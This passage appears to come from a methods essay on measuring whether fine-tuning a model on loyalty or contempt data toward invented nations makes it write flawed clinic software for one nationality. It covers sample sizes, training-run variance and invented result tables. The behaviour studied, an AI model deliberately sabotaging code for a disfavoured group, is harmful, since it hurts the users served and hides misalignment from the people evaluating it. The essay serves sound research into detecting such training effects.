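The tester therefore needs about 430 independent answers from each model. Many published tests use fewer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* used 160 answers per condition, with margins of error of 2 to 7 percentage points, so a test of that size could easily miss a rise of 5 points.

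This calculation covers only Sudrian clinics. To show that the loyalty model treats Sudrians worse than Norlanders, the tester has to compare the change for Sudrians with the change for Norlanders. If only the Sudrian rate rises, the four rates are 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. The bracket then contains four terms that add up to 0.2325, and n rises to about 730 answers for each combination of model and nationality.

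The required number also grows with the number of comparisons. Four comparisons between models, three outcomes and two kinds of wording make 24 tests, and at the 5% level about one would come out positive by chance. Dividing the 5% by 24 guards against this but raises the required number from 430 to about 850. Naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory requires a smaller number.

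The answers must also be independent. If the tester asks 20 questions 22 times each, the 440 answers mostly show how the model handles those 20 questions. Several hundred different tasks, with one answer to each, would be much more informative.

### How many training runs

Testing a model on thousands of different tasks can't make up for training it only once. Fine-tuning involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the examples, and this affects every answer the finished model gives. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, and they point out that their margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

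Suppose, as an invented example, that the rate of flawed software varies across training runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so two runs would differ by 5 points or more about 24% of the time, however many answers the tester collected.

To find the number of runs, the tester can add this variation to the earlier formula. With 200 answers from each run:

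runs = 7.84 × (0.03² + 0.0475 ÷ 200 + 0.03² + 0.09 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 7.8

That makes eight runs for each dataset, or about nine after a correction for small samples. Testing five datasets and their mirror images, with both real and invented countries, would then require 180 fine-tuned models. This is a lot, but Zhao and colleagues trained 120 for their experiment with goblins. A first round could use only the knowledge, loyalty and contempt datasets and their mirror images, with invented countries, which would require 54 models.

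*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is a good example of how to report such results, because it uses more than one threshold for how low an answer must score to count as misaligned. Depending on the threshold, misalignment fell after further training in 96% to 98.7% of 75 matched runs. The average fall varied much more, from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points. Reporting only one threshold would have given readers a false impression of how precisely the researchers knew the size of the effect.

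### What each result would mean

The table gives invented rates of flawed clinic software from the loyalty model. In each case, the knowledge model's rate is 5% for everyone.

| Explanation | Norlanders | No nationality | Sudrians | Sudrians, military wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad disregard | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Context-bound bias | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mere favouritism | 2% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
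| General damage | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| No effect | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The case for broad disregard would be strongest if Vesmarkers also got worse software and the same gap appeared in the bridge cases. Factual slant alone would not show disregard, since a model could repeat Norland's version of events and still care about Sudrians. Before concluding that the bias is context-bound, the tester should check whether military wording also raises the rate for Norlanders. If it does, that would suggest the model writes worse software for any army.

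Favouritism is harder to detect than disregard in this example because the fall from 5% to 2% is smaller than the rise from 5% to 10%. Detecting the fall would take about 585 answers per model, compared with 430 for the rise, before allowing for variation between runs.

A non-significant difference would not be enough to show that the training had no effect. If both models' true rates were 5%, nine runs with 200 answers each would give a 95% interval of about 3.4 percentage points either side of zero, which would rule out a rise of 5 points but not one of 2. The result would also count only if the model had passed the loyalty check, because the test requires a model that has learned to favour Norland.

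Which training set causes the harm matters as much as the pattern. If only the contempt model treated Sudrians worse, a supplier could keep the loyalty and remove the insults from its data. If the loyalty model also treated them worse, removing the insults would not be enough, and the supplier would have to find out whether adding duties to civilians helps. The duties model might take more care over Sudrian villagers just because its training answers mentioned civilians so often. Better software for Sudrian clinics would be more convincing evidence that the training generalizes, because none of those answers are about software.
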